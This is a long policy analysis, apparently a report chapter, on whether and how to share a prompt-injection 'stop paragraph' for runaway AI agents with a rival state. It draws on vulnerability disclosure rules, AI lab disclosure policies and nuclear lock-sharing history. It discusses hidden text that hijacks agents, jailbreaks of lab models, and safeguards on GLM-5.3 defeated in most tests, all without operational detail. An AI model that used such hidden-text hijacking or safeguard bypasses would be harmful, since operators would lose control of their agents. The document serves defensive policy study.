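Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who presented the charter, defended keeping some flaws secret because they let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Former officials told the Post that EternalBlue had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence. Defenders of the NSA can also point out that Microsoft had released its patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, and that most victims had not installed it. Once inside a network, NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so it infected some computers that had the patch.

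The late patch is a weak defence, because a patch in 2012 would have had five years to reach those computers instead of two months. The intelligence argument is stronger, but outsiders can't test it, because they can count the damage but not the attacks the NSA may have prevented. The case does show that a decision to keep an exploit has to allow for theft, which researchers' measured rates of rediscovery do not include. If rediscovery runs at 13.5% a year, adding a 5% yearly chance of theft (a figure invented for illustration) lowers the chance that a secret lasts three years from 65% to about 55%. The Heron paragraph would be easier to steal than EternalBlue, because an employee could memorise it.

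### What changed when AI began finding flaws in bulk

The equities process depends on flaws arriving slowly enough for ten departments to discuss them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. That is nearly six times as many flaws as the US government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the figure for 2025.

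Discovery on this scale weakens the case for secrecy, but disclosure also protects people less than it used to. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. In Verizon's 2026 figures, cited by SecurityWeek, the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to be using was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Hurrying also carries risks. Hendrix and Faler link rushed patches to a run of outages in November at organisations including Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, though the evidence they cite is only suggestive.

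Even a partial disclosure can now reveal a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit after being told roughly what it was about, before any public patch existed. A single case cannot show how often this works, but it suggests that a board that describes a flaw vaguely to a few organisations may have told them nearly everything. Companies are also shortening their own deadlines. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, starting in January 2028, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will allow makers 30 days.

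The United States has so far responded by adding a second system. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to check AI-found flaws and coordinate patches, working voluntarily with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, removes duplicate reports and passes the confirmed ones to makers through an existing government platform. It does not replace traditional disclosure programmes, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

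According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, Gold Eagle also relies on companies to volunteer information about how their models behave. This matters for stop methods because an American laboratory with a Heron paragraph might well take it there. FDD warns that companies will hold back if sharing exposes them to lawsuits or damages their reputation. They may also worry that the government will keep a flaw they report and use it for hacking. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, and it does not settle whether the government may do this.

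*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States needs to change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI will find so many more of them. Both authors know the process well, and Daniel helped run it. Healey had already warned in *Zero Day* that a new administration could reverse the default and keep flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. A surge in discoveries makes that reversal more tempting, because an agency with thousands of new flaws could disclose hundreds, publicize the number, and still keep more than it ever had.

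### Applying the process to a stop method

The American process covers what government agencies know, so it does not bind the Heron laboratory if the laboratory is a private company. The laboratory could tell the government about the paragraph, but if it did so under a non-disclosure agreement, the government might treat the paragraph as exempt from review.

If an agency did submit the paragraph, the board would first have to decide whether it reveals a vulnerability. The charter excludes some weaknesses, including the misuse of a product's ordinary features and the discovery that a product has no security features by design. The paragraph should still count as a vulnerability, because it makes the agents do something their operators never intended and, unlike the general weakness it exploits, is not public. An official who wanted to avoid a review could argue otherwise, on the grounds that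 language models are meant to obey text and that everyone already knows about prompt injection.

The lack of a quick patch is a harder problem. Lohn and Hoffman argued in *Securing AI* (2022), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that disclosure practices built for ordinary software would have to adapt, because repairing an AI model can be expensive, can make it perform worse and may not remove the weakness. Four years later, the reporting channels had not adapted. An early May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) estimates that a single prompt-injection finding in a leading model can affect hundreds of millions of users, and notes that existing intake forms and timelines were not designed for anything so large. A bill in the House of Representatives would add AI systems to the national database of vulnerabilities and create a federal procedure for reporting AI flaws.

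Under the British rules, the paragraph would probably stay secret because there is no patch. GCHQ wants a fix in place before it publishes, and disclosure without one could make Heron's users less safe. The American board would likely reach the same result through its first group of considerations. Both processes treat disclosure as a way to get rid of a flaw, but a rival would receive the Heron paragraph in order to use the flaw, and a patch that arrived too soon could stop the method from working. An official could therefore follow either procedure correctly and withhold the paragraph for lack of a patch, without considering how many people the runaway agents might harm.

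It is also unclear whom the board should notify. Microsoft can send a patch for a Windows flaw to most of the affected computers. Heron's developer can't update most of the computers running Heron, and some users have altered the model or run it inside another company's software. In an emergency, the firms that rent out servers may be more useful contacts because they can switch machines off. If Heron's developer were in the rival state, a routine notice could also put the paragraph in the rival government's hands. China, for example, requires makers to report new flaws to the authorities.

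Deliberately telling a rival government would go furthest beyond what the process was designed for. The charter allows the board to inform selected organisations and does not clearly rule out a rival, though its classified channels are meant for American agencies and allies. The fourth group of considerations covers only the diplomatic harm that would follow if others learned what the United States had known. It leaves out lives saved in the rival's country and runaway agents that come back across the border, so a board that wanted to weigh these would have to add them.

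The review would also have to move faster. Even if every agency agreed, the ordinary deadlines allow 13 business days between submission and disclosure. A one-day review applies when somebody is exploiting the flaw, but in the Heron emergency nobody is. The agents are out of control for some other reason, and the flaw is the way to stop them. A government could fix this in advance by also allowing the one-day review whenever a withheld flaw might end an emergency, at home or abroad.

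When governments disclose flaws, they already help their rivals, though only as a side effect. Microsoft's patch of March 2017 protected computers in Russia, China and Iran as well as those in the United States. That help was easy to give because it came through a company, looked the same for every customer and contained no working exploit. The Heron paragraph has none of these advantages, so someone in government would have to approve the transfer by name.

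## How AI companies decide whom to tell

The American and British procedures bind only government agencies, so private laboratories follow their own rules. These usually require coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after an agreed time. The software industry's customary deadline was 90 days. AI companies adopted the practice when their models began finding flaws in other people's programs, but the models soon became so good at finding them that the 90-day deadline was in doubt.

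### Who hears first, and how long they have

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in open-source software and in closed-source software it has permission to examine. A human researcher normally confirms the flaw before Anthropic reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the program. Anthropic includes a suggested patch if it has one.

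OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also starts with a private report but sets no deadline. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before it publishes. Google's Project Zero has a much stricter *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The team publishes on a fixed day, whether or not a patch exists, and has made five exceptions in 12 years.

| | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | OpenAI | Project Zero |
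|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | None | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish without consent | 7 days |
| If nobody responds | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or tell other bodies | Publishes at the deadline |
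| Once a patch exists | Usually waits 30 days before giving full technical details | Usually still seeks consent | Publishes at the deadline |

Anthropic's disclosure deadline used to be 90 days for all flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the company had assumed people would write fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Anthropic now sees more flaws being rediscovered as models improve.

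Project Zero shortened its deadlines in the same week, for similar reasons. It used to give users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published details of the flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) argues that this delay had become pointless, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic has kept a similar delay. The experiments by Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that it still has some value, since their agents found flaws from patches far more often than they managed to exploit them.

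Project Zero is phasing in its shorter deadline over more than a year because software makers warned against cutting it all at once. They said users would be exposed while makers were still speeding up their repairs, and makers might fix the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones. Some makers might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a software maker only if whoever found the flaw keeps to it. VulnCheck, a security firm, noticed that 10 of Anthropic's early findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had overdue reports on serious flaws, gave the software's maintainers another 30 days, and promised to publish after that.

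A deadline would suit the Heron paragraph poorly. Publication after 30 days would give the paragraph to everyone, while the developer still couldn't patch the copies that people had downloaded. Anthropic's policy has a more suitable clause. When a pattern affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to tell every affected party, and give each the help it needs to respond, before the public hears.

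### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of flaws. This was a larger decision than whom to tell about a single flaw.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

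Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it began adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these new members could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved the members into a wider programme that security professionals can apply to join.

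Anthropic's first agreements with its Project Glasswing partners restricted what they could pass on. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the partners had asked for confidentiality. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners must still allow reasonable time for patching and withhold details that would help someone build a weapon.

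Finding the flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* reports that by 22 May the company had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Its public dashboard for 2 November shows 5,087 flaws of all severities reported across 680 projects, with 629 patched. The two counts cover different things, but the patched share was 14% in May and 12% in November, so maintainers had not caught up.

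Companies repairing their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies had staff to do the work and did not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. Before sending a disclosure, a holder should therefore ask what the recipient can do with it. A rival's engineers could use the Heron paragraph within minutes but might take weeks to act on a long list of flaws in their agents' software.

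### The organisations left out, and China's response

Chinese companies got no access. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a complaint by analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC that the country's banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software that Mythos Preview had searched. Glasswing members could learn of the flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them themselves and would stay exposed for longer.

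The complaint is only partly right for open-source programs, because anyone in China can install a public patch. It is stronger for software that Chinese companies write themselves, since nobody with access to Mythos Preview was checking it. Chinese opinion was divided. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems before the capability spread.

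The security company Qihoo 360 responded by building its own tools. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that one of them, Tulongfeng, had found 3,432 flaws. The Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that no independent tests support Zhou's account. Zhou warned of "one-sided transparency", in which the United States could search Chinese systems for flaws but China could not search American ones. He argued that China needed an equivalent capability as a deterrent, like nuclear weapons.

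Red Hot Cyber reports that Qihoo 360 has also gathered a coalition of Chinese companies around its tools, much as Anthropic did, and that Qihoo is under US sanctions for allegedly supplying technology to the Chinese military. Glasswing gave Zhou a persuasive argument for this effort, though it probably wasn't the only cause, because Chinese companies already had commercial and military reasons to build such tools. If each country's companies share flaws only with their partners, an engineer who finds a flaw that threatens both sides has no contact on the other side to report it to.

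### The case for and against choosing the recipients

Anthropic's main defence of selective access is that it gave defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but the first, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, arrived in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis from late September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

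The head start therefore lasted about four months. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the partners had time to repair any single flaw but not to clear the backlog. Still, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own systems by May, and an immediate public release would have let attackers look for the same ones.

The most persistent objection is that a private company had too much power. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but object that it decided alone whose infrastructure to protect first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed would have had no say in the decision. Schneier and Lie also doubt that 50 large organisations had the right expertise. An attacker who understood medical devices, for example, might use such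 a model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not know to look for. The June expansion addressed some of this criticism, but Anthropic still chose the new members.

Schneier and Lie also complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's results, because it had published its successes without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic has since released more data. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on its dashboard and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. But Anthropic engaged the firms and sent them the findings that looked most serious first, so the rate for the rest may be lower. Schneier and Lie want independent audits, and funding to help academic and civil-society researchers get access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

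Competition law is another constraint. Companies that jointly decide who may have a product, or when to release it, can look like a cartel even if their purpose is safety. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Warning others about one dangerous flaw is probably much safer legally than jointly deciding to hold back a model, but a laboratory's lawyers may want days to confirm that, so it should ask them before an emergency.

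### Publishing to everyone

Sometimes a company has no reason to choose recipients. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find a method that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

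Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication put no users at risk and kept people from adopting a weak standard. A laboratory that found a stop paragraph in an unreleased model could be almost as open, because the developer could try to repair the model before anyone depended on it, as users already depend on Heron.

It is much harder to judge whether to publish a flaw when someone is using it for a purpose the finder might support. In early 2021 Google's security researchers exposed a hacking campaign that had used 11 zero-days against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. MIT Technology Review then reported that the hackers worked for a Western government and were carrying out a counterterrorism operation. Exposing the flaws ended the operation and caused disagreement inside Google.

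Google's defenders have the better argument as a general rule, though critics could say that it protected terrorists along with everyone else. A flaw in a phone endangers every owner, and another government might find it and use it for repression. Google also could not supervise the operation or judge whether it was worth the risk to its users. If a company made exceptions for friendly governments, it would have to decide which governments were friendly, and its customers abroad would stop trusting its patches. Project Zero's current policy gives makers seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are exploiting, whoever the attackers are.

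A cloud company's normal security policy could interrupt a rescue. Suppose the Heron laboratory gives the rival its paragraph for halting the runaway agents, and the rival's engineers put it on web pages. A cloud company's security team sees that someone is using hidden text to shut down its customers' agents. Following its policy, the team blocks the text and publishes a warning, and the remaining runaway agents on the company's servers keep running. The holder of the method may therefore need to tell the large cloud companies before a rescue begins, even though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

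### Flaws in the models themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their disclosure policies for ordinary software, and neither policy mentions weaknesses in another company's AI model. A lawyer could argue that an open-weight model such as Heron counts as open-source or third-party software, but the usual disclosure procedure ends with a patch, and there may not be one for a model's weakness.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that model developers need a way to tell one another about serious risks and how to reduce them, but companies mostly run separate channels for their own products. For instance, OpenAI pays outsiders who report safety problems in its systems, including text that can reliably hijack a user's agent. Someone who found a Heron-style paragraph for an OpenAI agent could report it to OpenAI, but would have to contact every other affected developer separately.

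In their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and for disclosure programmes that protect researchers who act in good faith from legal action. They also proposed a shared system to pass each report to everyone it concerns, since a trick that defeats one company's model often defeats another's. That system would have to be selective about who received a stop method. A central office that forwarded the Heron paragraph to every developer would be very useful in an emergency, but it would be a tempting target for spies even when there was no emergency.

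Competing laboratories can also agree to look for flaws in each other's models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Such an agreement gives the finder permission to test and a known contact, but a laboratory that finds a way to stop a rival state's model would probably have neither.

Reporting a flaw in a model can also have consequences that reporting a flaw in a program rarely has. In June 2026 Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, in a new Anthropic model. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's warning led the White House to shut down access to the model. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House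 had not raised Chinese access with it.

In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing the use of Mythos Preview in federal agencies while other efforts to blacklist Anthropic as a security risk continued. If an American laboratory tells its government about a method for stopping a dangerous AI system, officials might therefore do more than give advice. They might want the method for themselves, or use export controls to forbid the laboratory from sending it abroad.

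### Telling a company in a rival state

None of the three policies has a rule for a maker in a rival state. Read literally, they treat a Chinese maintainer of an open-source program like any other, so Anthropic would send a private report and start the 30-day period. But Anthropic left Chinese companies out of Glasswing, so a Chinese maintainer could receive a report on a flaw without getting access to the model that found it, which it could use to look for others.

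OpenAI's policy comes closest to permitting a warning to a rival government. It allows the company to report a flaw, without the maker's consent, to organisations inside or outside the United States that handle such reports, including the computer emergency teams (CERTs) that many countries maintain. OpenAI may also disclose a flaw when that is essential to protect other people's safety. Together these clauses could cover a call to the rival's CERT about Heron, but OpenAI wrote them to get flaws fixed, and they do not require it to call anyone.

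Under all three policies, what the rival learns, and when, depends largely on where the flawed software comes from. If Heron's developer is in the rival state, the laboratory sends the paragraph there at once in a routine report. If the developer is in the laboratory's own country, the rival is only a user of Heron, and users normally hear last, when the public does. The engineers trying to save the rival's electricity grid could then wait 30 days or more for a paragraph they could use immediately.

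## What happened when nuclear safeguards were offered to rivals

The American government has several times had to decide whether to share a nuclear safeguard with a rival. The best-documented example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon itself. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four such decisions made between 1961 and 2007. The United States described simple locks to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, kept complex ones from China and Pakistan, and shared other complex safeguards with Russia. Ding, a political scientist, attributes the pattern to how complicated the technology was and whether the engineers on each side trusted the other.

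### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the circuits that arm a nuclear weapon and completes them only when someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop unauthorized people from arming the weapon, such as a thief, a rogue officer, or an ally whose forces have it on their base. Separate devices guard against accidents. One kind keeps a missile's warhead from arming until the device senses the acceleration and free fall of a real flight.

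American weapons in Europe prompted the invention. Inspectors at an airfield in Germany found a German pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working American nuclear bombs, ready to take off at the first warning. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without American orders, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb.

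In a 1961 memo, Agnew described a prototype lock. A small coded receiver would sit deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a socket the crew could reach. Anyone trying to bypass the receiver would have to take the bomb apart and reassemble it.

| Device | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Blocked a space or a circuit in the weapon, and let two people hold half the code each |
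| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch, which the crew opened with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Control from an aircraft's cockpit |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes per weapon | One message could unlock a chosen group of weapons |
| Category F | 12 digits | A longer code and, at least in part, electronic operation |

An intruder with time and skill could wire around the early locks. In 1961, designers at the Livermore laboratory decided to work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone tampered with it, rather than on an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that the idea worked. With category D and F locks, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock makes the weapon useless until a factory rebuilds it.

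This made the lock much harder to share. The idea of a coded switch is easy to understand, but to fit a lock that cannot be bypassed, an engineer has to know how the weapon is laid out and which circuits matter. An engineer who learns how the lock detects tampering also learns something about how to tamper with it undetected. The designs remain secret, so outsiders can only infer how closely the lock and the weapon depend on each other.

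The United States had PALs, but its armed forces resisted using them for years. They eventually accepted PALs partly because locked weapons were safer to spread among many bases in a crisis, an early case of risk compensation. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the American defence secretary learned that many of the battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe still had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American weapons there still had mechanical locks.

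The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists design features such as PALs alongside procedures, guards and safety rules, and describes them as working together to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A country without PALs may therefore have some protection from the other measures, and it would still need those measures if it were given PALs.

### Describing the idea to the Soviet Union

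A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war neither government wanted, so the Kennedy administration had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons as well. In December 1962, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech. The speech is part of Ding's first case, which covers 1961 to 1963.

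McNaughton gave the Soviet Union the idea of a coded switch and a reason to copy it. Soviet engineers could design their own without an American blueprint, sample or visit. The disclosure did very little harm to American security, because knowing that a bomb has a lock does not reveal the code.

It is much less clear that the speech made anyone safer. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, dates the first American approach to Moscow about permissive action links (PALs) to 1971, though he may have meant an offer of design details, which would go further than a speech. He says the Soviet Union was not interested because it relied on people to watch the people who handled the weapons, but a former Soviet general's memoir implies that it had technical controls at some point. The case is good evidence that a state will describe a simple safeguard to its main enemy, but it gives little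 reason to think the enemy will adopt it.

### Refusing China

Ding's China case covers 1990 to 1999, but the first refusal he might have counted came before 1990. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the American laboratories' side of the story. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and pressed for closer contact with China, so he is not a neutral judge of whether that contact was worthwhile.

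In 1982 Agnew, who had left Los Alamos for private industry, became the first Westerner to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked him many questions about the American weapons programme, and he said he told them very little. He brought back rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse and a Chinese request for help with PALs. Hecker reports that US Department of Energy officials refused the request, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted.

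The legal argument was weaker than it sounded. The treaty forbids helping countries that aren't nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons, but China counted as a nuclear-weapon state because it had exploded one in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but giving China a lock whose code only China would hold does not obviously do either.

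The nuclear locks at issue in the 1990s were the complex kind. According to Ding, American officials feared that China might learn to "pick U.S. nuclear locks". The fear was reasonable, because engineers cannot explain why a lock resists tampering without discussing the attacks it resists. But the danger was fairly remote, since a Chinese team would have needed to obtain an American weapon before it could use what it had learned.

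In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China kept its nuclear weapons safe mainly through careful handling. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a weapon's explosives accidentally go off at a single point. When Hecker visited China that October, his hosts said they were particularly interested in working together on weapon safety and security.

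Hecker recommended a programme that would begin with basic science, to build trust, and also cover weapon safety. The State Department approved only work on preventing proliferation and guarding nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised the contacts. Most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. By Hecker's account, the American scientists lost touch with the Chinese weapons designers they had come to know.

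Even the reduced programme ended in 1999, when allegations of Chinese espionage reached the newspapers and cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. In 1995, an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. The programme's workshops began in 1996, so they cannot have been the source of the informant's documents, though Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s.

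A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel advised against cutting off scientific contacts, because they might improve the safety and control of the weapons. Hecker stresses that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

To restart the exchange, the general in charge of China's weapons development wanted a letter confirming that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would have accepted "legal" but not the claim that the United States had benefited, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme.

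Contact between civilian institutes lasted longer and led to a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI helped run an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre.

### Pakistan and the hidden kill switch

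Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of one. Khan's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* reports that Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, offered help with nuclear security that year, and that Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which runs the arsenal, accepted training but declined technology it considered intrusive or likely to expose secrets. Khan is a retired officer who once worked in the division and was writing to calm Western fears, so his praise for Pakistan's safeguards needs some caution, but he was well placed to know what Pakistan refused.

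The United States gave Pakistan simple nuclear security help, but not permissive action links (PALs). According to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, the training and equipment were worth about $100 million, roughly 1% of total US aid to Pakistan over the same period.

Both the United States and Pakistan had objections to sharing the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs). Pakistan feared that an American lock would contain a hidden kill switch that would let the United States disable its arsenal. This fear was understandable because a modern PAL already contains a mechanism for disabling its weapon, and the buyer of a sealed device cannot easily prove that only one set of codes will trigger it. According to Khan, Pakistan would also have had to reveal details of its weapon designs so that the locks would fit. American press reports about plans to seize Pakistani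 weapons in a crisis made both risks look worse.

The United States objected on legal grounds, because its export laws restrict the sharing of PALs, especially with countries outside the nonproliferation treaty. Some American officials also feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to deploy and disperse its weapons. Pakistan stored them apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and required two or sometimes three people to act together. A locked weapon on a missile may well be more dangerous than an unlocked one in a storeroom, so providing locks could have done harm if it had led Pakistan to abandon separate storage.

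In Feaver and Niou's models, the giver decides whether to help, but here the recipient turned down part of the offer. The rival could also refuse a program that the Heron laboratory sent it to install on the computers that run its electricity grid. The paragraph would be less alarming, because the rival's engineers could read every word and try it on an isolated copy of Heron first.

### Sharing complex safeguards with Russia

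The exchange with Russia went much further. Ding traces the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange from 1994 to 2007. Under this program, American and Russian weapons specialists shared complex safeguards for nuclear warheads.

American and Soviet nuclear scientists already knew one another from a 1988 experiment in checking compliance with test limits, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. When the Soviet Union broke up, its weapons laboratories ran short of money, and American officials feared that weapons, materials or expertise would leak out. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited the two main Russian laboratories in 1992. The programme that followed gave scientists far more freedom than they later had with China.

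Working together for years helps with complex safeguards because engineers pass on much of the important knowledge by working side by side, rather than in writing. They also learn how far they can rely on each other. The giver's engineers learn which of their counterparts' questions are about safety and which stray into weapon design. The recipient's engineers can check the work as it develops, which makes it harder to hide a switch in it than in a sealed device from abroad.

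### Steering each other without stating secrets

Experts can also help without disclosing the answer, a method known as negative guidance. The best-known example involves France, an American ally. A French scientist would describe what the French team intended to try, and an American would indicate whether it was a good idea. This could help the French avoid a dead end without the American ever stating a design.

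Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton University, revealed in 1989 that the United States had been sharing nuclear weapons information with France. History News Network compares the arrangement to a game of twenty questions and notes that it let American officials get around the laws on atomic secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that the White House confirmed sharing some information since 1972 but denied breaking the law. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* discusses declassified documents that confirm the practice and trace it to a decision by President Nixon in 1970.

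The comparison with twenty questions also shows the method's weakness. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one option from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the recipient may ask unlimited questions, the secret is safe only in a legal sense. The practical protection is that the recipient has to know enough to ask good questions and do its own work between answers.

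That protection would be weak in the Heron case. The rival's engineers could use an AI model to write a hundred kinds of stopping text, ask the laboratory which kind looked promising, and test variations on their own copy of Heron within hours. Negative guidance would still be useful if the rival had nearly found a method, because a single answer might save it a day and reveal little that it would not soon have discovered itself. If the rival was far behind, the laboratory would either have to answer so many questions that it might as well send the paragraph, or see the grid fail before the rival found a method.

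### Do complexity and trust explain the pattern?

Ding argues that one state can describe a simple safeguard to another from a distance, even if they don't trust each other. A description is not enough for a complex safeguard, so engineers from both states have to work closely together. The giver then risks revealing secrets about its own weapons, and the recipient risks exposing its designs or accepting a trap. In Ding's view, engineers who trust each other can manage these risks, but without that trust, governments will fail to share even when sharing would make both safer.

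| Recipient | Dates | Safeguard | Trust between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Low | The United States described them |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex locks | Low | The United States withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Low | No transfer of locks, despite simpler aid |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safeguards | High | The two sides shared them |

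The four cases fit this explanation, but they are too few to distinguish it well from others. Only the Soviet case involved a simple lock, and only the Russian case involved high trust. The technology also differed, since China wanted help with locks while the exchange with Russia covered warhead safety and security more broadly.

The Pakistani case offers a comparison that avoids some of these problems. At about the same time, the United States and Pakistan agreed on training and equipment but failed to agree on weapon locks (PALs). The complexity of the locks can explain that difference, and so can American export rules, which treated fences and training courses differently from PALs. General hostility can't explain it, because the two governments agreed on the other measures.

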